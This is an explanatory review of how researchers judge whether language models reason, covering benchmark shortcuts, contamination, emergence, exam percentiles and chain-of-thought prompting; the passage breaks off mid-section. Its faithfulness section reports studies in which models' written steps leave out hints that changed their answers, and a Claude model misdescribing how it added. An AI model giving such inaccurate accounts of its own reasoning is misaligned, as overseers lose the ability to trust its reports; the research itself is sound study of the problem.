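# How the evidence standards for attributing reasoning to AI have changed since 2019

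## What would count as evidence that a machine reasons?

Since about 2019, the long-running debate over whether machines can reason has centred on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and on what evidence would show that they reason. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* defines reasoning, in the everyday sense, as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other. Researchers have offered several kinds of evidence that language models do this: test scores, the models' written working, results on altered problems and unfamiliar puzzles, analysis of the models' internals and, most recently, proofs of open mathematical problems. Each kind has convinced some communities but not others.

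The question is hard to answer partly because "reasoning" has no settled meaning. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025), the computer scientist Bertram Højer compared definitions and found that one survey of the field contained two, and that it also separated formal from informal reasoning.

### How a language model produces text

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The program takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Given "The cat", a model might add "sat", then run again on "The cat sat". In symbols, the model computes p(xₜ | xₜ₋L, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of the next token given the last L tokens, where L is the most tokens the model can take in. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers. Training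 adjusts these numbers over an enormous body of text so that the tokens that came next in that text receive higher probability.

Each run of a language model performs a limited amount of computation, and a problem with many steps may need more. The model can get round this limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, called a chain of thought, and using them as a scratchpad. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result about transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. An idealised transformer that writes t(n) tokens of working on an input of length n can carry out any computation that takes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, t(n) steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists two main ways to obtain a chain of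 thought. A user can prompt for one, or developers can build a reasoning model, which is a language model they train, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful outputs), to write a long chain of thought before answering.

Researchers mostly test these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. The main worry about a good score is that it may come from a shortcut, a pattern that yields right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about Sammy, who wants to go where the people are. The options include a desert, a race track and "populated areas", and a bare association between "people" and "populated" is enough to pick the right one. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes another case, in which a model solves arithmetic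 word problems in one phrasing but struggles with them in another because it has learned the question's template rather than the arithmetic.

Contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in a model's training data, can let the model recall an answer instead of working it out. Nwadike and colleagues also count a milder form, in which the training data contain many problems of the same type as the test problems but not the test problems themselves. A school word problem can be routine for a model that has seen ten thousand others, while a model that has seen only three may have to work it out.

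An out-of-distribution test is meant to block both routes by using problems that differ systematically from those in the training data. Other researchers set test scores aside and look inside the network for a circuit, a set of connected components that together perform an identifiable computation.

### Three claims in one word

Saying that a system reasons can mean at least three different things. The weakest claim is that it reaches right conclusions on problems that need several steps. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to this when it treats reasoning as a function, the ability to break down a complex problem, apply logical rules and arrive at a correct conclusion. By that standard, a model that solves an equation step by step is reasoning, no matter how little it resembles a person.

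A stronger claim is that the system reaches its answers by a general procedure that also works on new cases. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use addition as an example in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). They count a network as competent at addition if it has learned an algorithm for adding, even one that no human uses. A network that stores a giant table of sums doesn't qualify, because it can't answer when a sum is missing from the table.

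Researchers disagree about how general the procedure must be. *Language and Thought* (2025) requires only that a system make reasonably good inferences across a wide range of the domains in which people reason, and do so by more than memorisation. It holds that models such as GPT-4 meet this standard. Nwadike and colleagues set a stricter one. They treat reasoning as a search in which the system chooses each step based on the result of the previous step and stops when a condition that depends on the problem is met. A procedure that always takes exactly five steps would not qualify, however often it was right.

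Højer proposes two conditions for measuring generality. Rewording a problem without changing its logic should shift the model's next-token probabilities by no more than a small amount ε. If a statement y follows from x by a logical rule, the model should assign y a probability of at least 1 − δ after x. For a perfectly consistent model, ε and δ would both be zero.

The third claim is that the system reaches its conclusions by the kind of process people use. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard terms, which come from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also run the same algorithm on the same basic operations. The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, checks only weak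 equivalence. Richardson and colleagues consider strong equivalence between a transformer and a brain unattainable and unnecessary. They propose a looser standard, a match on seven features of how the work gets done, including trial and revision, and tolerance of uncertainty. They judge that current AI agents carry out some of the seven and merely display others.

A single result can support the claim about outcomes without supporting the claim about human process. Suppose that a network, without using a calculator, correctly adds a thousand randomly chosen pairs of twelve-digit numbers. The sums show that it gets right answers, and it very probably has a general procedure too, because there are about 8 × 10²³ such pairs and no training set could hold more than a tiny fraction of them. But they don't show whether the network works from right to left and carries digits, as a schoolchild does,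 or uses a quite different method that is just as exact. Millière and Rathkopf argue that using a different method should not count against the network, and they call the assumption that a method unlike ours cannot be general "mechanistic chauvinism".

Some critics think a language model cannot reason, whatever tests show, because it only predicts the next token. In the most careful version of this argument, Højer says that a language model is a mapping from a context to a probability distribution, that nothing in its training enforces logic, and that any consistency it has therefore reflects regularities in the data. On this view, low values of ε and δ would show only that the mapping is stable, and "inference", in the statistician's sense, would be a better word than "reasoning". Højer is right that training does not guarantee consistency, but the formalism does not distinguish a lookup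 table from an algorithm. A program that adds perfectly also maps a context to a distribution, with all the probability on the right continuation. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026) argues, by contrast, that a system that imitates thinking out loud, tests the paths it produces and tries again is doing some form of reasoning, though a brittle one and fundamentally unlike the human kind.

### How much a result proves

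A pass on a test is evidence of reasoning only in so far as a system that reasons would be more likely to pass than one that uses a shortcut. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. It is the probability of the result if the system reasons, divided by the probability of the same result if the system uses a shortcut. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the size of the revision:

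odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

In an invented example, an observer starts with a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, that a system uses a general reasoning procedure rather than shortcuts. A system that reasons would pass a test 90% of the time, and one that uses shortcuts would pass 80% of the time. If the system passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125, and the probability that it reasons rises to only about 22%. If a system using shortcuts would pass only 5% of the time, the ratio is 18, the odds become 4.5 to 1, and the probability rises to about 82%. The same result is stronger evidence in the second case because a system without the ability would be much less likely to pass, which the score alone doesn't show.

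| Test (all numbers invented; starting probability 20%) | Reasoner passes | Shortcut-user passes | Probability of reasoning after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts usually work | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Shortcuts rarely work | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| Shortcuts rarely work, but an unrelated obstacle trips up half the reasoners who would have passed | 45% | 5% | 69% | 13% |

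Contamination can move a test from the second row to the first even if its questions stay the same. Even ten independent passes on weak tests, each with a ratio of 1.125, would raise the observer's confidence only to about 45%. Real tests are seldom independent, because a shortcut that works on one often works on the next.

The last row concerns failures. Millière and Rathkopf point out that performance can differ from competence in both directions. A student can pass by cheating, or know the material and fail because of nerves. In their view, researchers who study language models apply this distinction almost only to successes. Yet a model can fail because the test demands an awkward answer format or leaves no room to work through the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions models that cannot answer in the required format but still assign the probabilities expected of a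 system with the tested ability. It also names two opposite errors, anthropomorphism (reading human-like tendencies into outputs too easily) and anthropocentric bias (dismissing a capacity because it does not look human).

The calculation assumes that a system either reasons or uses a shortcut, but Millière and Rathkopf cite small networks in which a general algorithm and memorised answers existed side by side. The result also depends on the observer's starting odds. Someone who began at 1 to 99 would reach only about 15% after the strong pass that took the first observer to 82%, and someone who rules out reasoning in language models by definition would remain at zero whatever the test showed.

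What counts as evidence also depends on which claim is being tested. If the claim is that a machine reasons the way people do, the rival explanation is a general method that people do not use, rather than a shortcut. A machine using such a method would pass about as often as one that reasons like a person, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and even a very high score is almost no evidence for the claim.

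In practice, researchers don't know in advance how well a shortcut would do, whether 80% or 5%. Much of the experimental work since 2019 is best read as an attempt to find out.

### McDermott's warning about names

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to attribute an ability to a program without evidence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), when programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He called these names "wishful mnemonics". In a passage that Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he wrote that a researcher who labels the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". He proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that G0034 implements some part of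 understanding.

Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, extended the warning to benchmarks, which are often named after the skill their makers hope to test. Quanta Magazine has since applied it to "chain of thought", "thinking tokens" and "reasoning model". "Reasoning model" describes how developers trained a system, so replacing it with "G0034 model" would remove no evidence that the system reasons. But a presumptuous name is not evidence that a system lacks the ability, either.

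### From BERT to the proofs of 2026

The systems under dispute changed a great deal over the period. In 2019 many researchers worked with BERT, a model that Google had released the year before and trained to fill in missing words. OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in 2020 and could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In 2022 researchers found that prompting a model for a chain of thought improved its answers to simple logic and maths problems. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in 2024. In 2025 reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry, and in September the company released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Kai Williams reported in *An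 Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that on November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof working with Anthropic's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

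## Why did a high benchmark score stop being enough?

### Scores against a human baseline

In 2019, researchers usually judged a language system by comparing its average score on a suite of benchmarks with a human score. The best-known suite was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Its nine tasks included deciding whether two questions ask the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. Developers trained a model such as BERT further on each task's examples (fine-tuning), then sent its answers to a server that held the private test data.

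The human score came from Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave non-expert crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items. The workers averaged 87.1. The best system scored 83.9 in late May 2019, and another reached 88.4 by early July.

Nangia and Bowman had called their estimate of human performance conservative, and their data support that. On the items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT scored 83.5. BERT beat the workers on the question-matching task, but it had trained on 364,000 examples and they had seen 20. When Nangia and Bowman cut BERT's training to 500 examples per task, its average fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

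GLUE's makers responded with a harder suite, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which excluded proposed tasks that BERT already did too well on. On the eight remaining tasks, people scored 89.8 and the best BERT baseline scored 71.5. Wang and colleagues expected this gap to be hard to close, but Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human score with 89.9 on 29 December 2020, about nineteen months after the launch.

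*DeBERTa* (2020) calls its model's result a milestone toward general AI but says the model had not reached human-level understanding, because people can solve a new task with little or no demonstration by recombining what they know. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that the model had passed the human average across a suite of language tasks, not the human score on every task. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) criticises the wider habit of treating a particular collection of tasks as a general marker of progress in language understanding.

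The human baselines were weak too. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, found that on most SuperGLUE tasks people had answered only 100 test items, while systems answered the full set. Workers on one task earned $3.60 an hour. Some of the official answers were also wrong or doubtful. For example, one passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". A system that has learned the quirks of the data may gain a point on this item that a careful reader would lose.

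### An argument test without the arguments

The main problem is that a system can match people by using a shortcut, and better baselines would not have solved that. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines one such case. Each problem in the test gives a claim, a reason for it and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated assumption that links the reason to the claim. In one problem, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would make the same reason support the opposite claim.

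Niven and Kao tested BERT on choosing which of two warrants connects a reason to a claim. Its best run out of 20 got 77% right, three points below the average for people without training in the task. This surprised them because the problems require knowledge about the world that nobody had given BERT. So they trained and tested BERT on the two warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run still got 71% right. With no argument for a warrant to fit, that score had to come from differences in how the test's writers had worded right and wrong warrants.

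Niven and Kao defined three measures of how useful such a verbal cue is. For a cue k, a word or a pair of adjacent words, in a set of n problems:

- applicability, αₖ, is the number of problems in which k appears in one warrant but not the other;
- productivity, πₖ, is the share of those αₖ problems in which the warrant containing k is the right one;
- coverage, ξₖ, is αₖ / n.

With two warrants to choose from, a cue is useful if picking the warrant that contains it is right more than half the time. The strongest single-word cue was "not", which appeared in just one of the two warrants in 64% of problems (its coverage). Picking that warrant was right in 61% of those problems (its productivity). In 100 typical problems, this method would get about 39 of those 64 right, and guessing on the other 36 would add about 18, for a total of 57.

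That is well short of 71%, so BERT was not relying on "not" alone. The word was an even weaker cue in the test portion of the data, with a productivity of 52% and a coverage of 77%, and the same rule would have scored under 52% there. Niven and Kao found many other cues, including "is", "do", "will not" and "cannot". They also found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did, which suggests that it had learned to combine subtler signals.

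To remove the cues, they added a second version of every problem, with the claim negated so that the wrong warrant became the right one. A system that looks only at the warrants makes the same choice in both versions, so it gets exactly one of the two right, whichever cues it uses. On this balanced test, BERT's mean score was 50% and its best run scored 53%.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension", but one step in their argument is weak. They explained the six-point gap between 71% and 77% by adding the four points gained when BERT was also given the reason to the two gained when it was also given the claim. These gains compare the best of 20 unstable runs, and the median run did worse with either addition than with the warrants alone. The balanced test is much stronger evidence. It shows that the fine-tuned network relied on cues, but it does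 not rule out that BERT could have learned the task from better data than 1,210 problems in which cues worked.

### Predicting where a shortcut will fail

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether BERT relied on shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. BERT scored 84% on the standard test, MNLI, after training on about 393,000 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues suspected that it had learned three rules of thumb, so they built a new test, HANS, with 10,000 sentence pairs for each rule. Each rule gave the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the other half.

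| Rule: a premise implies… | Premise | What the rule wrongly infers | BERT where the rule works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence built from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| any complete grammatical unit inside it (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

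Guessing would have scored 50% in every cell. Three other models that McCoy and colleagues tested failed in the same lopsided way. Crowdworkers found HANS fairly hard and averaged 76%, but they did about equally well whether or not the rules gave the right answer. Three linguists averaged 97%.

The training data explain much of the failure. MNLI has 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it, so training rarely penalizes a network for adopting the rule. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS.

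That perfect score could have come from memorising the sentence patterns, so McCoy and colleagues held some patterns back from training. BERT had learned something more general than the patterns, but much less than English grammar. It did well on unseen sentences that opened with words such as "probably" or "certainly", but scored 0% on unseen passive sentences where the implication did hold. Another group's test used comparisons, such as which of two animals is nastier. On the cases in that test that defeat the word-overlap rule, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

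Not every investigation found shortcuts. In *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020) measured whether BERT, when answering questions about everyday facts, internally linked each answer most strongly to the relevant concept in the question, such as "countryside" to "bird". Before fine-tuning, the best of BERT's 144 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, did this 47% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Answers tended to be more accurate when these links were stronger. Picking the best head overstates the result, since the average head made the link only 12% of the time, but the finding still counts against assuming that every good score in this period came from shortcuts in the wording.

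### Arithmetic without a training set

The experiments on BERT exploited the way developers then fine-tuned language models, on thousands of examples from the same source as the test. The models learned the test's quirks from those examples. GPT-3 did not need fine-tuning. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested it "few-shot", with a handful of examples in the prompt, which is far too few for a model to learn that "not" marks the right answer 61% of the time.

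Arithmetic was the clearest case, because Brown and colleagues could generate new problems at random, 2,000 of each kind. GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions right, 80% of three-digit additions and 94% of three-digit subtractions. When they searched the training data for the three-digit problems, written in symbols or words, they found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Recall of those exact strings could therefore account for less than one percentage point of either score. GPT-3 also often forgot to carry a 1, a mistake one would expect from a slip in calculation rather than from misremembering a table.

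GPT-3 did not have the full schoolbook method, though. It got only about 25% of four-digit problems right and about 10% of five-digit ones. Occasional errors in a sound method would not make accuracy fall so steeply. If 80% accuracy on three-digit problems reflects a success rate of about 93% per digit, GPT-3 should still have solved about 74% of four-digit problems. Either the procedure worked only for short numbers or something else interfered, such as the way GPT-3's tokeniser split longer numbers into irregular pieces.

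Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found a sign of dependence on the training data that a search for exact matches would miss. They used GPT-J, a smaller model whose training text is public, and counted how often each number occurred in it. They then compared accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers with accuracy on the least common tenth:

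Δ = accuracy(top 10% by frequency) − accuracy(bottom 10%)

"Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning" (2022) found that GPT-J was more accurate on arithmetic problems whose numbers appeared more often in its pretraining data. With two examples in the prompt, the model got 36% of multiplication problems right overall, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on problems with the most common 10% of numbers than on those with the least common 10%. On addition problems, it scored 88% overall, and the gap was 17 points. The model was also over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, a less common number.

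Razeghi and colleagues argue that if a model had learned to multiply, its accuracy would not depend on how common the numbers are. That is true of an exact algorithm, but an imperfect one might still be more reliable on familiar numbers, as a person's mental arithmetic is. Common numbers are also often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Difficulty alone can hardly explain a gap of 78 points. The gap does not imply that the model had stored the answers, but it does imply that an average score can hide a large difference in ability between common and rare inputs.

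### Did abilities appear suddenly?

Larger models did better, and on some tasks the improvement looked abrupt. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3 stayed near zero as its size grew, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a different model family, did the same at 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at full size. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM, which has the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

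This meant that a model's failure at a task was no longer strong evidence that models of its kind would never be able to do it. Some readers also took the jumps as a sign that a network had suddenly acquired a new procedure.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a product of the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises their argument: all-or-nothing measures such as exact match show sharp jumps where measures of the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. Suppose that an answer is L tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that errors are independent. The chance of a fully correct answer is then

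accuracy = pᴸ

If a model has probability p of getting each token right, its accuracy on a five-token answer is 3% when p is 0.5, 17% when p is 0.7, 59% when p is 0.9 and 95% when p is 0.99. As the model steadily improves, its score stays low at first and then rises sharply.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six tasks, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They doubted that this was the whole explanation, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer in which errors can build up.

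Du and colleagues tested that doubt in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They ran models from successive stages of training on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they used two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), summed over the options and averaged over questions. Performance on all three measures stayed flat until the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, fell below a threshold, and then improved. They proposed defining emergence by that loss instead of by model size. A review of the dispute, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), rejects both blanket positions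 and concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on how the model learns.

The argument that sudden jumps in scores come from the choice of metric is convincing for long answers marked all-or-nothing, including arithmetic, but Du and colleagues' result limits how far it extends. Whether scores rise suddenly or gradually is also poor evidence about reasoning, because a general procedure can become reliable gradually, and a model can cross a threshold on an exam like MMLU by storing more facts.

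### The bar exam percentile

By 2023 developers were giving models exams written for people. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The claim spread widely, partly because a percentile seems self-explanatory.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez examined the claim that GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on the bar exam. That figure matched results from a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July and scores tend to be lower. Martínez estimated that, among July candidates, GPT-4 would rank below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays. He put its overall score at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers. Among people who passed, he put it at about the 48th overall and the 15th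 on the essays.

These estimates change the comparison group but not GPT-4's score, which was still comfortably a pass. They weaken the inference from that score to a rank among lawyers. The fall on the essays matters most for that inference, since essays ask candidates to construct an argument instead of choosing one. Examiners also trust the bar exam because people who pass it usually have other skills that it doesn't test. Nobody had shown that the same correlation holds for language models, and no choice of comparison group could show it.

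### What the safeguards can't exclude

Hidden test sets are the oldest of several protections benchmark makers have tried. SuperGLUE kept its test labels private and limited each user to two submissions a day and six a month, so that nobody could work out the answers by trial and error. Private labels keep developers from training on the answers, but a model can still score well by using a shortcut that works on both the public and hidden problems. BERT scored 84% on a held-out MNLI test set, yet the same model failed HANS. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a test drawn from the same source as the training data may not show whether a model has learned the intended task.

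A model can't recall newly written problems if they were finished after its training data were collected and don't borrow from older material. It can still recognise a familiar type of problem, and the problems stop being new once someone publishes them or developers start training for them. Declerck and colleagues warn that when people keep writing problems to defeat the current model, the resulting test can overemphasise rare cases and depends on that model's weaknesses. Such worries also led researchers to alter known problems, as in GSM-Symbolic, and to create puzzles meant to resemble nothing in the training data, as in ARC.

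Contamination checks search the training data for the test problems. Brown and colleagues searched for two ways of writing each sum, so they would have missed the same numbers in a table. Searches for matching text also miss paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can't run them at all when a company keeps its training data private, which is why Razeghi and colleagues used GPT-J. Finding a match doesn't prove that the model used what it had seen. Comparing accuracy on the matched problems with accuracy on the rest is more informative, but the matched problems may simply be easier.

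Unlike these safeguards, Niven and Kao's warrants-only test estimates how well a system could score without the ability in question, which is the half of the likelihood ratio that the safeguards leave out. But the test needs a task that a system can still attempt when part of the input is missing, and usually no one can answer a mathematics problem with half its text removed.

### Harder tests, and who still relies on scores

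Harder benchmarks have not lasted much longer than SuperGLUE. GPQA, a set of science questions that experts wrote to be difficult even for people with a search engine, appeared in November 2023, when GPT-4 scored 39%. Less than a year later, OpenAI's o1 scored 78% on GPQA's hardest portion, above the experts OpenAI had recruited for comparison. When FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems from professional mathematicians, appeared in late 2024, models solved under 2% of it. Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that models had reached 94% by September 2026.

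Scores can saturate like this because models have become much better at the underlying work or because they have become better at the test, and the score alone doesn't show which. Both can be true of the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in software, and models now do a great deal of real programming. But according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The second fault is the same as the shower-gel problem, although SWE-bench Verified was built with much more care.

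AI companies still publish benchmark scores with every major release, and forecasters use them to track progress. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index. These users treat scores as evidence of which model is more capable and how fast the best ones are improving. For them, a shortcut matters mainly if it stops working outside the test. This use is reasonable, and it requires only the weakest claim about reasoning, that a model gets the right answers.

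Researchers who want to know whether a model has a general procedure, as McCoy and colleagues did, follow up a high score by testing the model without the cues it may have relied on. Those who define reasoning by how a system chooses its steps, as Nwadike and colleagues do, have less use for any score, because a marked answer doesn't show the steps that led to it.

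## Do a model's written steps show that it reasons?

In 2022, researchers at Google prompted models to write out a chain of thought, which seemed to show how the models reached their answers. The steps often read like a careful person's working, and many people took them as direct evidence of reasoning. Later experiments showed that the text can omit what determined the answer, and that a model often doesn't need much of the text to reach its answer. Neither finding shows that the model does not reason, though people often cite both as proof that it doesn't.

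### From worked examples to reasoning models

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added written steps to the example questions and answers in a few-shot prompt. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the steps show that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria had if it started with 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. It answered 27 when the prompt had no written steps. When the prompt included them, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

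Google's PaLM set a new record on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, when its prompt contained eight examples that included written steps. The largest GPT-3 and PaLM models more than doubled their GSM8K scores with this kind of prompt. Much smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than they did without them. On problems that take a single step, the prompt raised scores very little or lowered them.

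Reasoning models write such steps without being shown examples. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the first, o1, on 12 September. On that year's AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. OpenAI disclosed little about how it trained o1 beyond saying that it used reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

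In DeepSeek's method, the model writes 16 chains of thought for each problem, each ending in an answer. A program then gives each output a reward r for a correct final answer and for the required layout, and compares it with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes outputs with a positive A more probable and outputs with a negative A less probable. If all 16 outputs have the right layout and 4 have the right answer, each correct output gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A correct output with a false step in the middle gets the same +1.73 as one whose steps are all correct, because the reward doesn't depend on the steps.

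During training, the AIME score of DeepSeek's first model of this kind, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had explicitly taught it to. Partway through one chain, it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It also mixed Chinese and English in its chains. DeepSeek trained the successor, R1, with an added reward for keeping to one language, which made the chains easier to read but the model slightly less accurate.

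### Why the steps looked like evidence

Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but noted that how to explain its computation fully remained an open question. They read the working behind 50 correct GSM8K answers from LaMDA, a Google model, and found it sound in 48 cases. They also prompted models to write only dots before the answer, or to write the steps after the answer instead of before it. Neither change improved on ordinary prompting, so the benefit seemed to come from the content of the steps. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that a chain of thought would allow it to "read the mind" of a model, assuming the chain was legible and faithful. A chain is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

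The rival explanation is that a model trained on a vast amount of human working can write plausible steps for an answer that it reached in some other way. Researchers have tested this by planting hints, by cutting or corrupting the steps, by replacing them with dots or irrelevant text, and by measuring the effect of each step. From the results, people have drawn three conclusions that are easy to run together:

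- the steps are not a faithful report of how the model got its answer;
- the model does not need the steps;
- the model does not reason.

A model may reason, need its written steps to reach the answer, or accurately report in those steps how it got there, and any of these can be true without the others. For example, a bookkeeper might add a column in her head and then invent some working for the file. She has done the sum, but she didn't need the written working, and it doesn't show how she did it.

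### Planting a hint

In a hint test, a researcher asks a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The faithfulness score is the share of switched answers for which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

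Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 biased models with cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues shifted the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention the cues. In 2025, a group at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written steps acknowledged it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

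Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each kind, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The share of these answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

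Small differences between these scores mean little, because the scores depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In earlier work, Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Young also found that about 87.5% of the chains, but only 28.6% of the final answers, contained words acknowledging the hint. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody had asked for a list of influences.

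Hint tests support the first conclusion, that a chain can leave out a decisive cause of the answer. So does the case of a Claude model that described carrying digits when it had added in a different way internally. But hint tests provide little evidence about whether the model needed its steps, since it may have used them to argue for the hinted option. They also provide little evidence about reasoning in general, because the researcher has supplied a shortcut.

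### Cutting and corrupting the steps

Researchers have to change a model's written steps to find out whether its answers depend on them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model at Anthropic in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one test, they cut each chain of steps short after every sentence in turn and asked for the answer immediately. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

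In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 in its written steps and got the right answer, 7.2%. When the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in those steps, the model went on to compute 6% and picked a wrong option, so in this case its answer clearly came from the written numbers.

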